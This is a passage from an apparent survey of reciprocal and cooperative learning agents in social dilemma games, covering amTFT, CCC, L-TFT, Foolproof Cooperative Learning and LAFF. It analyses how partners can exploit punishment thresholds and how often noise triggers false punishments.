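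Learning the response removes only some of these requirements. Reciprocators still need to know the partner's rewards, which was one of the objections to the earlier agents. Imitators don't, but they assume that the partner's payoffs mirror their own. Morri and colleagues relax this assumption a little, since their method also worked when the two players' payoffs differed in size but were ranked in the same order.

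Imitation and amTFT also require computation at different times. An amTFT agent may simulate thousands of steps for each move, but it can respond to a stranger's first theft. An imitator chooses its moves without simulations, but it learned its response over many games with a particular innovator. Eccles et al. and Zhou et al. both measure success by what the partner learns during training, so their results don't show how the agents would treat a stranger.

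A switching rule is also easier to inspect. A designer can see how much an amTFT agent tolerates and how long it punishes, and can prove that, under stated conditions, a partner gains nothing by cheating. The formula for an imitator's reward shows only what training encourages. How the agent actually responds depends on the network's weights, and a designer can find that out only by testing.

*The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the imitator experiments, left open how to make reciprocity both clear and scalable. In the longer paper, they suggested learning what to reciprocate and then switching sharply between policies, and Morri and colleagues later did something close to this. amTFT remains the better-supported choice for a two-player game with a good simulator and known payoffs. The case for learned responses is strongest in games like Cleanup,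 where maximising the group's total may require some players to clean while others eat, and no single policy counts as cooperation.

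## Reciprocity towards a partner that is still learning, 2018–2026

The theorem for amTFT assumes a partner that knows the agent's rule and chooses the best response to it. A reinforcement learner learns only from the rewards that followed its earlier moves. It will stop stealing coins only if stealing earns it less, on average, than leaving them alone. It may never learn that stealing earns less if the punishment comes too late or follows too few of its thefts, or if it rarely cooperates for long enough to see what that earns.

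Delay matters because learners discount future rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their Coins agents with γ = 0.98, so a loss 34 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one. Suppose a theft brings 1 point and the later punishment takes away 1.5. The theft then lowers the learner's discounted return only if the punishment comes within 20 steps. In their training games, a new coin appeared on an empty board with probability 0.1 at each step, so an agent would wait ten steps on average for its first chance to retaliate.

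### A fixed teacher and a selfish learner

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT on such a partner. They fixed one player's strategy, called this player the teacher, and trained a selfish deep learner against it in Coins. The payoffs from their earlier matches show what the learner stood to gain from each of the two trained policies:

| Teacher | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
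|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 109 |
| Always defects | −56 | 2 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 |

The learner moved towards the better option in each case. It learned to exploit the teacher that always cooperated and to grab every coin against the one that always defected, though learning against the defector took much longer. A trained defector reaches coins so quickly that a beginner hardly ever gets one and has little to learn from. With amTFT, the learner came to cooperate, and both players earned more than when the teacher always defected. A designer who cares only about their own agent's score therefore has a reason to choose amTFT over a selfish policy.

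This test is harder than a match against a constant defector because the learner was free to find any way of cheating, including stealing too little to exceed the tolerance threshold. But it may not have had the information to stay below that threshold. The network that Lerer and Peysakhovich describe for Coins takes only the positions of the players and coins as input. If the learner used the same inputs, it could not tell whether the teacher was punishing it or how much tolerance was left, so it had to play the same way throughout. A learner with a memory might steal a coin or two and then stop.

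They also tried the experiment in the Pong Player's Dilemma but abandoned it, so the evidence that amTFT can teach a learner comes from one game. They explain that teaching cooperation in Pong "requires a low discount rate", which presumably means a learner that gives distant rewards nearly full weight, and their training method became unstable under that condition. A player loses points only when the ball gets past the paddle, so the consequences of a punishment take a while to arrive. A partner also had less to gain from cooperating with amTFT in Pong, at most 2.5 points by their own figures, compared with 33 in Coins.

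### The choice of a learning algorithm as a move

The amTFT teacher had finished learning before the game began. If two companies deploy agents that keep learning, each company must choose a learning algorithm without controlling the other's choice. In *Efficient Learning Equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) treat the choice of algorithm as the strategy. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither designer could earn more by switching algorithms while the other does not. This must be true for every game in some class, because the designers don't know in advance which game their agents will play.

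Most research on learning in games requires only that the algorithms eventually settle into an equilibrium of the game they are learning. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 3. Two learners may settle on A swerving and B going straight, which is an equilibrium of the game. But if A's designer had submitted a program that always goes straight, B's learner would have learned to swerve and A would have got 3, so the algorithms themselves were not in equilibrium.

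Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, construct such algorithms for repeated matrix games with unknown payoffs. The players begin by trying every combination of moves. This takes four rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with one player cooperating twice and then defecting twice while the other alternates. Both players then know the payoff table, so they compute an equilibrium of the single-round game and play it. Each punishes the other for any departure from the plan. "Efficient" means that cheating stops being profitable after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of moves and the precision required.

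In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this procedure quickly and reliably arrives at the wrong outcome, because the single-round equilibrium is mutual defection. Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that a version aiming for the highest total payoff exists. Both results assume that each player sees the other's moves and payoffs. When players see each other's moves but only their own payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium does not always exist, although it does in games where the players' interests coincide. An agent that learns only from its own rewards falls under this second case.

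### Learning tit-for-tat

The definition covers deep learners too, but trying out every combination of policies is impossible in a game like Coins. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes an alternative called learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT). The designers agree on a welfare function, which ranks joint outcomes, and on a way of learning to maximise it. In the experiments, the welfare function is the sum of the two players' rewards. Each agent then learns the cooperative policy as it plays, and punishes a partner that doesn't seem to be doing the same.

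Defection therefore has an unusual meaning here. A cooperative beginner will make many harmful moves by mistake, and the agent must distinguish it from a selfish learner that makes similar moves. It keeps two models of its partner. One assumes a cooperative learner that explores at some unknown rate, and the other simply fits whatever the partner has been doing. For each recent move a in state s, the agent compares the probabilities that the two models gave it:

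$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log P_{\text{coop}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log P_{\text{free}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

If Δ is well below zero, cooperative learning explains the partner's behaviour poorly. To judge whether a negative Δ could be due to chance, the agent recalculates it on many random resamples of the record. It concludes that the partner has defected when the q-th quantile of the results, averaged over recent episodes, falls below zero. At q = 0.95, roughly 95% of the resamples must give a negative Δ, while at q = 0.55 a bare majority is enough.

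A defection is stronger evidence of selfishness later in training than it is early on. The learners choose moves at random, favouring those with higher estimated values, and a "temperature" that falls during training controls how random they are. If a cooperative learner estimates that cooperating is worth 1 point more than defecting, it still defects 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 but only 0.7% of the time at 0.2, so a selfish learner is hardest to detect early in training.

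After detecting a defection, the agent spends one 20-step episode playing a policy it has trained to minimise its partner's reward, and announces that it is punishing. A partner that uses the same algorithm then neither retaliates nor learns from the episode, which prevents the cycle of retaliation that two amTFT agents can fall into.

Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In Coins, Clifton and Riché had to treat moves with nearly equal values as equivalent. Otherwise, the test could misclassify a different route to a coin as defection, as Grim did.

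L-TFT punished an ordinary selfish learner successfully but did not teach it to cooperate. Clifton and Riché's earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that play in the Prisoner's Dilemma ended in mutual defection. In Coins, the selfish learner earned less than it would have with a copy of itself, and L-TFT earned very little. They regard these losses as appropriate for a deterrent. The punishment can deter a designer from choosing a selfish algorithm, but the algorithm itself can't respond to it. The timing may explain the contrast with amTFT. L-TFT tests its partner at the end of an episode and punishes in the next one. Reinforcement learners usually treat each episode as a separate game, and a learner that does so gives no weight to the next episode, so it never associates the punishment with its own defection.

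### An exploiter that knows the test

Clifton and Riché also built an opponent to exploit the test. It runs its own copy of the test, using a guess at q, and acts selfishly whenever it predicts that the test won't detect it. They then treated the choice of algorithm as a game between two designers and measured average payoffs over the first 4,000 steps of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2. The table lists some of these payoffs, with the L-TFT agent's first.

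| | Partner: L-TFT, q = 0.55 | Partner: L-TFT, q = 0.95 | Partner: exploiter, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-TFT, q = 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| L-TFT, q = 0.95 | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The exploiter does well when it assumes the correct cutoff, but does badly when the agent's cutoff is stricter than assumed. A designer can therefore gain by keeping q secret or choosing it at random. In the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché calculate from the full set of results, the first designer picks q = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and q = 0.55 otherwise, and the two sides earn −1.23 and −1.08.

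More surprisingly, the second designer in that equilibrium usually chooses L-TFT with q = 0.55 rather than the exploiter. This suspicious agent earns more than a cautious one when they play each other, presumably because it often punishes without cause and its partner doesn't retaliate against an announced punishment. The rule that prevents feuds therefore gives each designer a reason to make its own agent quicker to punish.

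These differences are small compared with the noise. The pairing of q = 0.55 with q = 0.95 appears twice in the table, once from each side, and the cautious agent's payoff is −1.38 in one and −1.21 in the other. The exploiter's advantage over a suspicious L-TFT agent is smaller still (−0.98 against −1.06), with standard errors of up to 0.1. Clifton and Riché report that every pairing reached mutual cooperation by the end, so any exploitation happens early.

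No theorem covers the version that tests its partner in this way. The theorem in the earlier draft assumes that each agent can verify whether its partner is following the agreed algorithm. The agent spends the start of each block of play improving a policy and the rest using it. This policy is cooperative if the partner followed the algorithm throughout the previous block, and punishing otherwise. Learning has to take up a shrinking share of the time, so that errors in half-learned policies don't affect the long-run average. The theorem also requires the effect of the game's starting point to fade whatever the players do, an assumption Clifton and Riché call unrealistic.

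### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a statistical test by assuming that the agents share a schedule of exploratory moves. Any other departure from the cooperative policy counts as defection. The method also assumes that agents see everyone's actions and rewards, and that the players have symmetric positions. It applies to a Markov game that the players repeat many times, as in Munoz de Cote and Littman's work, and it punishes defection in later repetitions.

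Each agent learns what a given partner earns on average by cooperating, $V^c$, by defecting while the others cooperate, $V^d$, and under the harshest retaliation, $V^r$. The number of games for which it punishes is the smallest whole number that is at least

$$\frac{V^d - V^c}{V^c - V^r}.$$

With Axelrod's payoffs this is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. A partner who defects once and then suffers one round of retaliation earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as for two rounds of cooperation. That is enough for an equilibrium, which requires only that defecting bring no gain, but it gives a learner no reason to prefer cooperation. The algorithm seems to be stricter in practice, because its pseudocode also sets a new count when the partner fails to cooperate during a punishment.

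If the best joint plan favours one player, the agents rotate the roles from one game to the next. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 10 and its partner loses 3, so the players do best by taking turns defecting, for an average of 3.5 each. An agent that demanded cooperation from both players every time would miss this higher payoff.

Jacq and colleagues prove that their method is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, though the proof excludes groups of players who defect together. In experiments on small matrix and grid games, they matched the method against standard selfish learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the selfish learners eventually earned less than they would have by adopting the method themselves. Morri and colleagues summarise the experiments less favourably, saying that the method mostly prevented exploitation by a standard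 learner but brought about cooperation only when several players used it. If so, it has the same limitation as L-TFT, in that a designer would have reason to adopt it but a learner already in play would not necessarily adapt.

### Teaching with one's own rewards

Both methods need the partner's rewards. Morri and colleagues' switching agent, which they presented in an October 2026 preprint as Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, does not. Its cooperative policy maximises its own value plus an estimate of the partner's, taken from its own Q function with the players' places changed:

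$$Q^{C}(s,a,b) = Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\, Q(s,\hat{b}(a),a).$$

Here a is the agent's move, b the partner's and $\hat b(a)$ the predicted reply. For the defecting policy, the agent subtracts the last term instead. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and with α = 1 a single round works out as follows, assuming that the prediction is correct:

| Partner's move | Agent's move | Agent's payoff | Payoff with places changed | Sum | Difference |
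|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sum is higher for cooperation whatever the partner does, so an agent that always used the cooperative policy would keep cooperating with a defector. This is why a PPO learner could exploit it.

The agent protects itself by playing its defecting policy for K steps whenever its running total of shortfalls passes a threshold, which noise alone can cause. In this game a defection adds 3 to the total, because the agent expected 3 points and got 0. The term with the players' places swapped cancels because it depends on the predicted reply, not on what the partner did. The total therefore measures the agent's loss, whereas amTFT's debit measures the partner's gain. The defecting policy is adversarial and not merely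 selfish, so the agent will accept some loss to make defection less rewarding for the learner. The preprint gives no values for K or the threshold, although they determine how promptly and how often the agent punishes the learner.

Morri and colleagues tested two versions against a PPO learner, one that had learned both policies beforehand and one that learned them during the same games as its partner. The table gives joint payoffs per round at the end of training.

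| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | Switching agent, trained beforehand | Switching agent, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone loses a point, so cautious players forage instead. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each is tempted to undercut the other slightly. The figure there was 16.8 ± 2.9, against a baseline of 14 ± 4, so the agent that was still learning may not have helped.

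The Prisoner's Dilemma result is strong because neither the agent nor the learner began with a cooperative policy and the agent never saw its partner's rewards. It doesn't contradict Brafman and Tennenholtz's negative result, which concerns guarantees across whole classes of games and against any substitute algorithm. Morri and colleagues tested one learning algorithm, and their agent could respond within a few moves of a defection. Agents that calculate how their moves will alter a partner's next learning step need to know more about how the partner learns.

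### Punishment and the division of labour

The advantage of switching disappeared in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. The switching agent and a PPO learner earned a joint reward of 16 ± 2, compared with 18 ± 5 for the always-cooperating agent and a PPO learner, and 14 ± 5 for two PPO learners. Morri and colleagues suggest that switching helps less when the players' main difficulty is coordination.

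There are good reasons to expect this. A learner that loses reward after defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one other move to try. In CleanUp-Lite it could clean, eat fewer apples, keep out of range of the beam or fire back, and it can't tell from the punishment which of these would end it. The best plan may also be for one player to clean while the other eats. The cleaner may then count its partner's eating as a shortfall and punish it for following the plan.

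Stag Hunt is also a coordination game, but switching raised the joint payoff to almost 8, compared with 6.7 for the always-cooperating agent. The learner had to find only one move, and the agent was already making it. Punishment therefore seems likely to fail when the players still have to work out who should do what, rather than in coordination games generally.

Five runs of each pairing are too few to show even that switching did worse in CleanUp-Lite. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the difference of 2 points has a standard error of

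$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{5} + \frac{2^2}{5}} \approx 2.4.$$

A 95% confidence interval for the advantage of always cooperating runs from about −4 to 8, so the switching agent could well be better. Neither agent clearly beats a second PPO learner. The PPO learner removed more dirt with the switching agent, 189 pieces compared with 160, as one would expect if punishment had taught it something, but the 160 has an uncertainty of 90. With this much variation, detecting a true difference of 2 points in joint reward four times out of five would take nearly 60 runs of each agent.

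## Misjudged partners and exploitation: what the guarantees cover

Papers on reciprocal agents often claim that their agents resist exploitation, but they mean different things by it. A designer might want any of the following:

- Limited loss. The agent loses little to a partner that always defects, which is what the Safety score measures.
- Deterrence. A selfish partner earns the most by cooperating, so it has no reason to exploit the agent.
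- A payoff floor. The agent earns at least some set amount, such as the payoff of mutual defection, against a stated class of partners.
- Protection from harm. The agent still does acceptably well against a partner that will give up reward of its own to hurt it.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a looser test, under which an agent is robust if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. An amTFT agent passes this test, even though a constant defector can exploit it again after every punishment.

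The table sorts the claims made for the agents described so far.

| Agent | Kind of claim | What the claim is | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Deterrence | Cooperating is the partner's best response | Exact policies and values, no tolerance, exchangeability, a dominant defecting policy, enough to lose from punishment |
| CCC | Deterrence | A partner that holds the agent's average below its threshold earns no more than from mutual defection | An endless game in which early luck fades, and defecting policies that form an equilibrium |
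| CCC | Payoff floor | The agent averages at least the mutual-defection payoff | The same, and a partner that learns a long-run best response |
| L-TFT | Deterrence | No designer gains by submitting another algorithm | Agents can verify each other's algorithms |
| Foolproof Cooperative Learning | Deterrence | The same | A repeated symmetric game, visible actions and rewards, a shared schedule of exploratory moves |
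| Imitators, Reciprocators, Morri and colleagues' agent | No theorem | Experiments with particular learners | |

The table omits limited loss because researchers have only measured it in experiments. In Coins and the two versions of Pong, amTFT and CCC avoided 48% to 87% of the loss that an unconditional cooperator suffered against a defector. The table also omits protection from harm, and Peysakhovich and Lerer explicitly say that CCC does not provide it.

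A strategy can deter exploitation without protecting the agent from harm, as a made-up game shows. The game adds two moves to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player can leave, which gives both players 0 for that round, or sabotage, which costs the saboteur 1 point and gives the partner −10 unless the partner has left. No selfish or cooperative player would choose either move, so neither of an agent's two learned policies contains them, and the conditions of both 2017 theorems still hold. Against a constant saboteur, a CCC agent defects and loses 10 points every round, when it could have had 0 by leaving. An amTFT agent keeps cooperating, because sabotage earns the saboteur 4 points less than cooperation would, which makes the saboteur's debit negative. Both theorems remain true because the saboteur gains nothing.

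### What a CCC agent lets a partner take

The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of punishment apply the published rules to simple cases. They are not experimental results.

Suppose a partner defects in a fraction x of rounds, evenly spaced, while a CCC agent cooperates throughout. The agent's average payoff per round is $(1-x)\rho_{CC} + x\rho_{CD}$. Its threshold is the same expression with α in place of x. If x is slightly less than α, the agent's average stays above the threshold, so it cooperates forever.

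With Axelrod's payoffs and α = 0.1, a partner that defects every eleventh round never provokes a response from a CCC agent. As the partner's share of defections approaches 10%, its average payoff rises towards 3.2 points a round and the agent's falls towards 2.7. The partner can't do better than this in the long run, so its best response is to defect at just under the permitted rate, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

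A partner can also save up its cheating. After n cooperative rounds and m defections, the agent's average is still above the threshold if

$$m < \frac{n\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.1, this allows 1,111 defections after 10,000 cooperative rounds. A partner that knows a game will last 1,000 rounds can cooperate for the first 900 and defect for the last 100. The partner gains 200 points and the agent loses 300, but the agent never has reason to respond.

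A smaller α reduces the loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer used 0.05 in Fishery. With the simplified payoffs given earlier for that game, a careful cheat would earn about 3.05 points a minute instead of 3 and leave the agent with 2.85. But the threshold for short games also allows for bad luck, by starting from the 10th percentile of simulated cooperative games. Suppose the agent's reward has an average of 3 points a step and a standard deviation of 2. The allowance for luck is then about 24 points after 100 steps and 77 after 1,000, while the allowance from α grows from 15 points to 150 and becomes the larger of the two. A partner can steal from either allowance, though one that uses up the whole allowance for luck will sometimes set off a punishment when luck is bad.

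### What an amTFT agent lets a partner take

An amTFT agent tolerates a fixed amount of cheating rather than a share of the game. In Coins, where a cooperative partner earned 65 points against amTFT, a threshold of 3 points would let a cheating partner gain less than 5% extra.

A constant defector earns less than this careful exploiter but leaves the agent worse off. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example with a threshold of 3, the agent cooperates through two defections and then punishes for four rounds. In each six-round cycle, the defector earns 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 points, or 2.33 a round. That is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating, so deterrence works. The agent earns 4 points in the same six rounds, or 0.67 a round, compared with the 1 it would earn by always defecting. Over 1,000 rounds, it loses more than 300 points by trying to restore cooperation.

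Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making the punishment more severe each time. If an agent with no tolerance punishes for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8 and so on, a constant defector exploits it in 9 of the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 334 if every punishment lasts 2 rounds. But punishments for offences the partner didn't commit grow just as fast. If the agent wrongly accuses an honest partner once in every 100 cooperative rounds, and both defect during the punishment, they would spend about a quarter of the first 1,000 rounds in punishment and two-thirds of the first 3,000, as the agent gradually became a grim-trigger player.

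### How often noise sets off a punishment

An honest partner's debits should average zero, but an agent has to estimate them. Suppose the errors are independent, follow a normal distribution around zero, and have standard deviation s, and the tolerance threshold is 10s. After 100 noisy debits, the running total also has a standard deviation of 10s, so it has a 16% chance of being above the threshold at that point. It may also have crossed the threshold earlier and come back, which roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm:

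$$P(\text{false alarm within 100 debits}) \approx 2\,[1 - \Phi(1)] \approx 0.32,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula treats the total as if it moved continuously. Allowing for separate steps lowers the figure to about 0.29.

An amTFT agent sets the debit to zero whenever its partner takes exactly the prescribed action, so only the other steps count toward the risk of a false alarm. If an honest partner chooses a different but equally good move on one step in five, a 500-step game of Coins contains 100 noisy debits, and nearly three games in ten would include a false alarm.

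A higher threshold makes false alarms less likely but lets a partner take more before the agent punishes it. If s is 0.2 points, a threshold of 10s is 2 points. Cutting the chance of a false alarm to 5% requires a threshold of about 19s, or 3.8 points. A thief could then take three coins unpunished, and the agent would lose 6 points.

In Morri and colleagues' agent, the running total cannot fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit. In amTFT's pseudocode, by contrast, negative debits lower the balance, so a partner that has wasted 10 points through clumsy play can steal 10 points before the balance returns to zero. But the floor at zero in Morri and colleagues' agent also keeps the total from drifting away from the threshold. With the same errors and a threshold of 10s, the total crosses after about 100 steps on average by the continuous formula, or about 125 with discrete steps,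 so an honest partner would face roughly four false alarms in 500 noisy steps.

Engineers who monitor machinery with such a running total usually subtract a small allowance at every step, which pulls the total back towards zero. Morri and colleagues' published rule has no such allowance. Subtracting 0.2s a step would lengthen the average time between false alarms from 125 steps to about 1,000, but a partner could then take an average of 0.2s a step indefinitely, exposing the agent to the same permanent loss as a CCC agent.

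### How severely to punish

The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of longer punishments for an agent that detects every defection immediately, punishes for k rounds, and wrongly accuses an honest partner on average once per 100 cooperative rounds. Both players defect during punishments. Payoffs are per-round averages in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| k | Constant defector earns | Agent earns against it | Honest partner earns | Partner's gain from honesty |
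|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 | 2.96 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.90 | 1.24 |
| 15 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 2.74 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 2.33 | 1.25 |

The partner has the strongest reason to be honest when punishment lasts about 15 rounds. Lengthening it further weakens that reason, because the extra rounds take more from honest partners than from cheats, who already earn little more than they would under mutual defection. If false alarms were less frequent, the best length would be greater.

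The table assumes that the accused partner accepts its punishment, which a copy of the agent would not do. Suppose two amTFT agents, A and B, both have a threshold of 3 and a safety factor of 1.5, and an estimation error pushes A's balance just past 3 although B has done nothing wrong.

| Rounds | A | B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | D | C | A punishes B without cause |
| 3 | D | D | B begins to punish A for rounds 1 and 2 |
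| 4–5 | C | D | A has finished, but B has not |
| 6 | D | D | A begins to punish B for rounds 4 and 5 |
| 7–8 | D | C | B has finished, but A has not |

Rounds 3 to 8 then repeat indefinitely, and each player averages 2 points a round. A threshold of 3 is enough to stop a feud over one accidental defection, but not a feud over a false alarm.

Raising both thresholds doesn't help. Let τ be the threshold, g what a player gains per round by defecting against a cooperator, and ℓ what a player loses per round when mutual defection replaces cooperation. The punishment must cost the partner more than ατ, so it lasts more than ατ/ℓ rounds. If the partner goes on cooperating for that long, it will count a gain to the punisher of more than ατg/ℓ. This exceeds its own threshold whenever

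$$\alpha g \geq \ell.$$

The threshold cancels out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, g = ℓ = 2 and α > 1, so a false alarm always leads to retaliation between copies whose balances start near zero. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich's payoffs give g = 109 − 68 = 41 and ℓ = 68 − 2 = 66 over a whole game, so with α below about 1.6 a false alarm can pass without retaliation. In Pong, g is about twice ℓ, so retaliation should follow.

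The experiments fit this pattern. Two amTFT agents lost about 8% of the possible gains from cooperation in Coins, 27% in Pong and 57% in Risky Pong. Feuds may not explain the whole difference, since the rollouts in Risky Pong were also much noisier. L-TFT agents avoid the problem by announcing their punishments, but this works only if the partner believes the announcement.

### A limit on the partner's lead

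Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, asked how far a tit-for-tat player can fall behind its partner. They assumed that the partner knows the player's rule and first move, is infinitely patient and never makes a mistake. They call a strategy essentially unbeatable if the partner's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. In Axelrod's game that limit is 5 points, even after a million rounds.

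They prove that, in a symmetric two-player game, tit-for-tat has this property if and only if the game is an exact potential game. In a symmetric game, that means the partner's lead in any round depends separately on the two moves: it equals $f(x) - f(y)$ for some function f, where x is the partner's move and y the player's. A tit-for-tat player's move is always the partner's previous one, so the leads over rounds 0 to N add up to

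$$[f(x_0) - f(y_0)] + [f(x_1) - f(x_0)] + \dots + [f(x_N) - f(x_{N-1})] = f(x_N) - f(y_0).$$

In the difference between the two players' total scores, every move cancels out except the first and the last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner can take a 5-point lead by defecting while the agent cooperates, but before it can do so again, it has to cooperate while the agent defects, which gives the 5 points back.

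Every symmetric game with two moves is a potential game, as are standard two-player models of public goods and shared resources. Rock-paper-scissors is not, and a partner there can win every round against a tit-for-tat player, who repeats the partner's last move. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) shows that potential games are also exactly the symmetric games in which tit-for-tat by itself forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal.

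A small gap between the players' scores doesn't mean that either does well. Always defecting is also essentially unbeatable, yet it earns only 1 point a round against itself. A partner that wants to harm a tit-for-tat player can hold it to 1 point a round by always defecting. Tit-for-tat still gives partial protection, because the partner loses as much as the player does, apart from one round's lead.

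Strategies that forgive defection lose the guarantee. Duersch and colleagues' proof does not cover tit-for-two-tats or win-stay lose-shift, and a partner that defects every other round against tit-for-two-tats gains 5 points on it every two rounds. The deep agents have the same weakness. The careful cheat described above gains up to half a point a round on a CCC agent, and in Coins a constant defector finished 46 points ahead of amTFT. Wang and colleagues' agent would have the guarantee if it detected and copied its partner's degree of cooperation exactly, in a game where payoffs change in proportion to that degree. But it is designed to cooperate slightly more than its partner, so the partner's lead can keep growing.

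To apply the theorem directly to a game like Coins, one would have to treat each whole game as a single move, a choice between a cooperative and a defecting policy, and know for certain which policy the partner had chosen. Duersch and colleagues leave open the case of more than two players.

### Learning from a partner without rewarding bullies

Tit-for-tat never learns, so it misses opportunities that an adaptive agent would find. An agent that learns a best response has the opposite weakness, which DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, set out to remove. They illustrate it with a game of Chicken:

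| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

As in Brafman and Tennenholtz's version, a designer who knows that Row learns best responses will submit a bully that always goes straight, which leaves Row with a payoff of 0.25. Taking turns would give each player 0.625.

The LAFF algorithm chooses among several strategies, including one that learns a best response, one that bullies a partner that will adapt, and one that leads the partner towards the egalitarian outcome that FolkEgal also targets. It starts with the strategy that would earn the most if the partner were the type that strategy suits. If its earnings so far, plus some slack that shrinks over time, fall below that amount, it moves to the next strategy. If it finds evidence of exploitation, it switches to enforcing the fair outcome.

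DiGiovanni and Tewari measure success by regret, the total by which an agent falls short of a benchmark. They prove that LAFF's average regret per round shrinks towards zero against three classes of partner, each with its own benchmark: fixed strategies with a short memory, learners that find a best response, and arbitrary adversaries. They also prove that an exploitative partner's regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. An agent that persistently tries to exploit LAFF therefore loses a constant amount per round on average, which gives designers a reason not to build one.

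A fair outcome must also be enforceable. If it gives the partner $u_2$ a round, the partner can guarantee itself $\mu_2$, and the most it can gain by deviating is r, then a punishment lasting K rounds must satisfy

$$K u_2 \geq K \mu_2 + r + \epsilon$$

for some positive ε. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this becomes 2K ≥ 2 + ε, so one round of punishment is too short and two are enough if ε is at most 2. That is one round more than Jacq and colleagues' formula gives.

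These guarantees apply to a much simpler setting than deep agents usually face. They cover a single matrix game in which both players know the full payoff table, see each other's moves and share a public source of random numbers. Each strategy responds to the last K rounds, and even with two moves per player there are 1,024 possible states for K = 2 and more than 4 million for K = 5. The guarantees also assume that short-memory partners play every move with nonzero probability. This excludes plain tit-for-tat, though LAFF did well in experiments against a strategy that breaks this condition.

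Some of the restrictions are unavoidable. DiGiovanni and Tewari recall that no algorithm can guarantee a best response to a partner that might either always cooperate or play grim trigger. Only defecting would reveal which, but defecting would end cooperation with a grim-trigger partner. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves a related result for games with three or more moves per player. For some of these games and some finite list of candidate strategies, every possible learner will earn less than the best strategy on the list against at least one adaptive partner. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* points out that even when the other players have short memories, an early deviation can change what they observe later, and so alter their play long after they have forgotten the deviation.

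A payoff floor is much easier to guarantee. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) presents a method whose total shortfall from the maximin value, the most a player can secure against any opponent, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is about 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 points per round. The guarantee holds against any opponent, including a malicious one. In the sabotage game the floor would be 0, which is better than −10 but below the 3 points from mutual cooperation. The paper leaves games with states to future work.

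### Training an agent to cheat

Where no theorem applies, researchers can train an opponent to exploit an agent and measure how much the opponent wins. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did this for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiters won about 1 unit a round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later ones. The paper treats these figures as lower bounds, since a better-trained exploiter might win more.

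Few studies have tested reciprocal agents in this way. Lerer and Peysakhovich did so with a selfish learner in Coins, and Morri and colleagues effectively did so in their experiments with a frozen agent. In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, every one-sided defection lowers the joint payoff from 6 to 4, so an average of 5.99 means that the learner had almost stopped defecting by the end of training. Both learners pursued their own rewards, so these experiments tested deterrence rather than protection from harm.

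Hand-written opponents are less demanding. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) tests an agent that adjusts its trust in its partner during a match. The agent had the highest success rate in a tournament that included strategies that cooperate at first and then defect. But these opponents change their behaviour on a schedule, so they can't look for the moment when trust is highest or stop defecting just before trust runs out.

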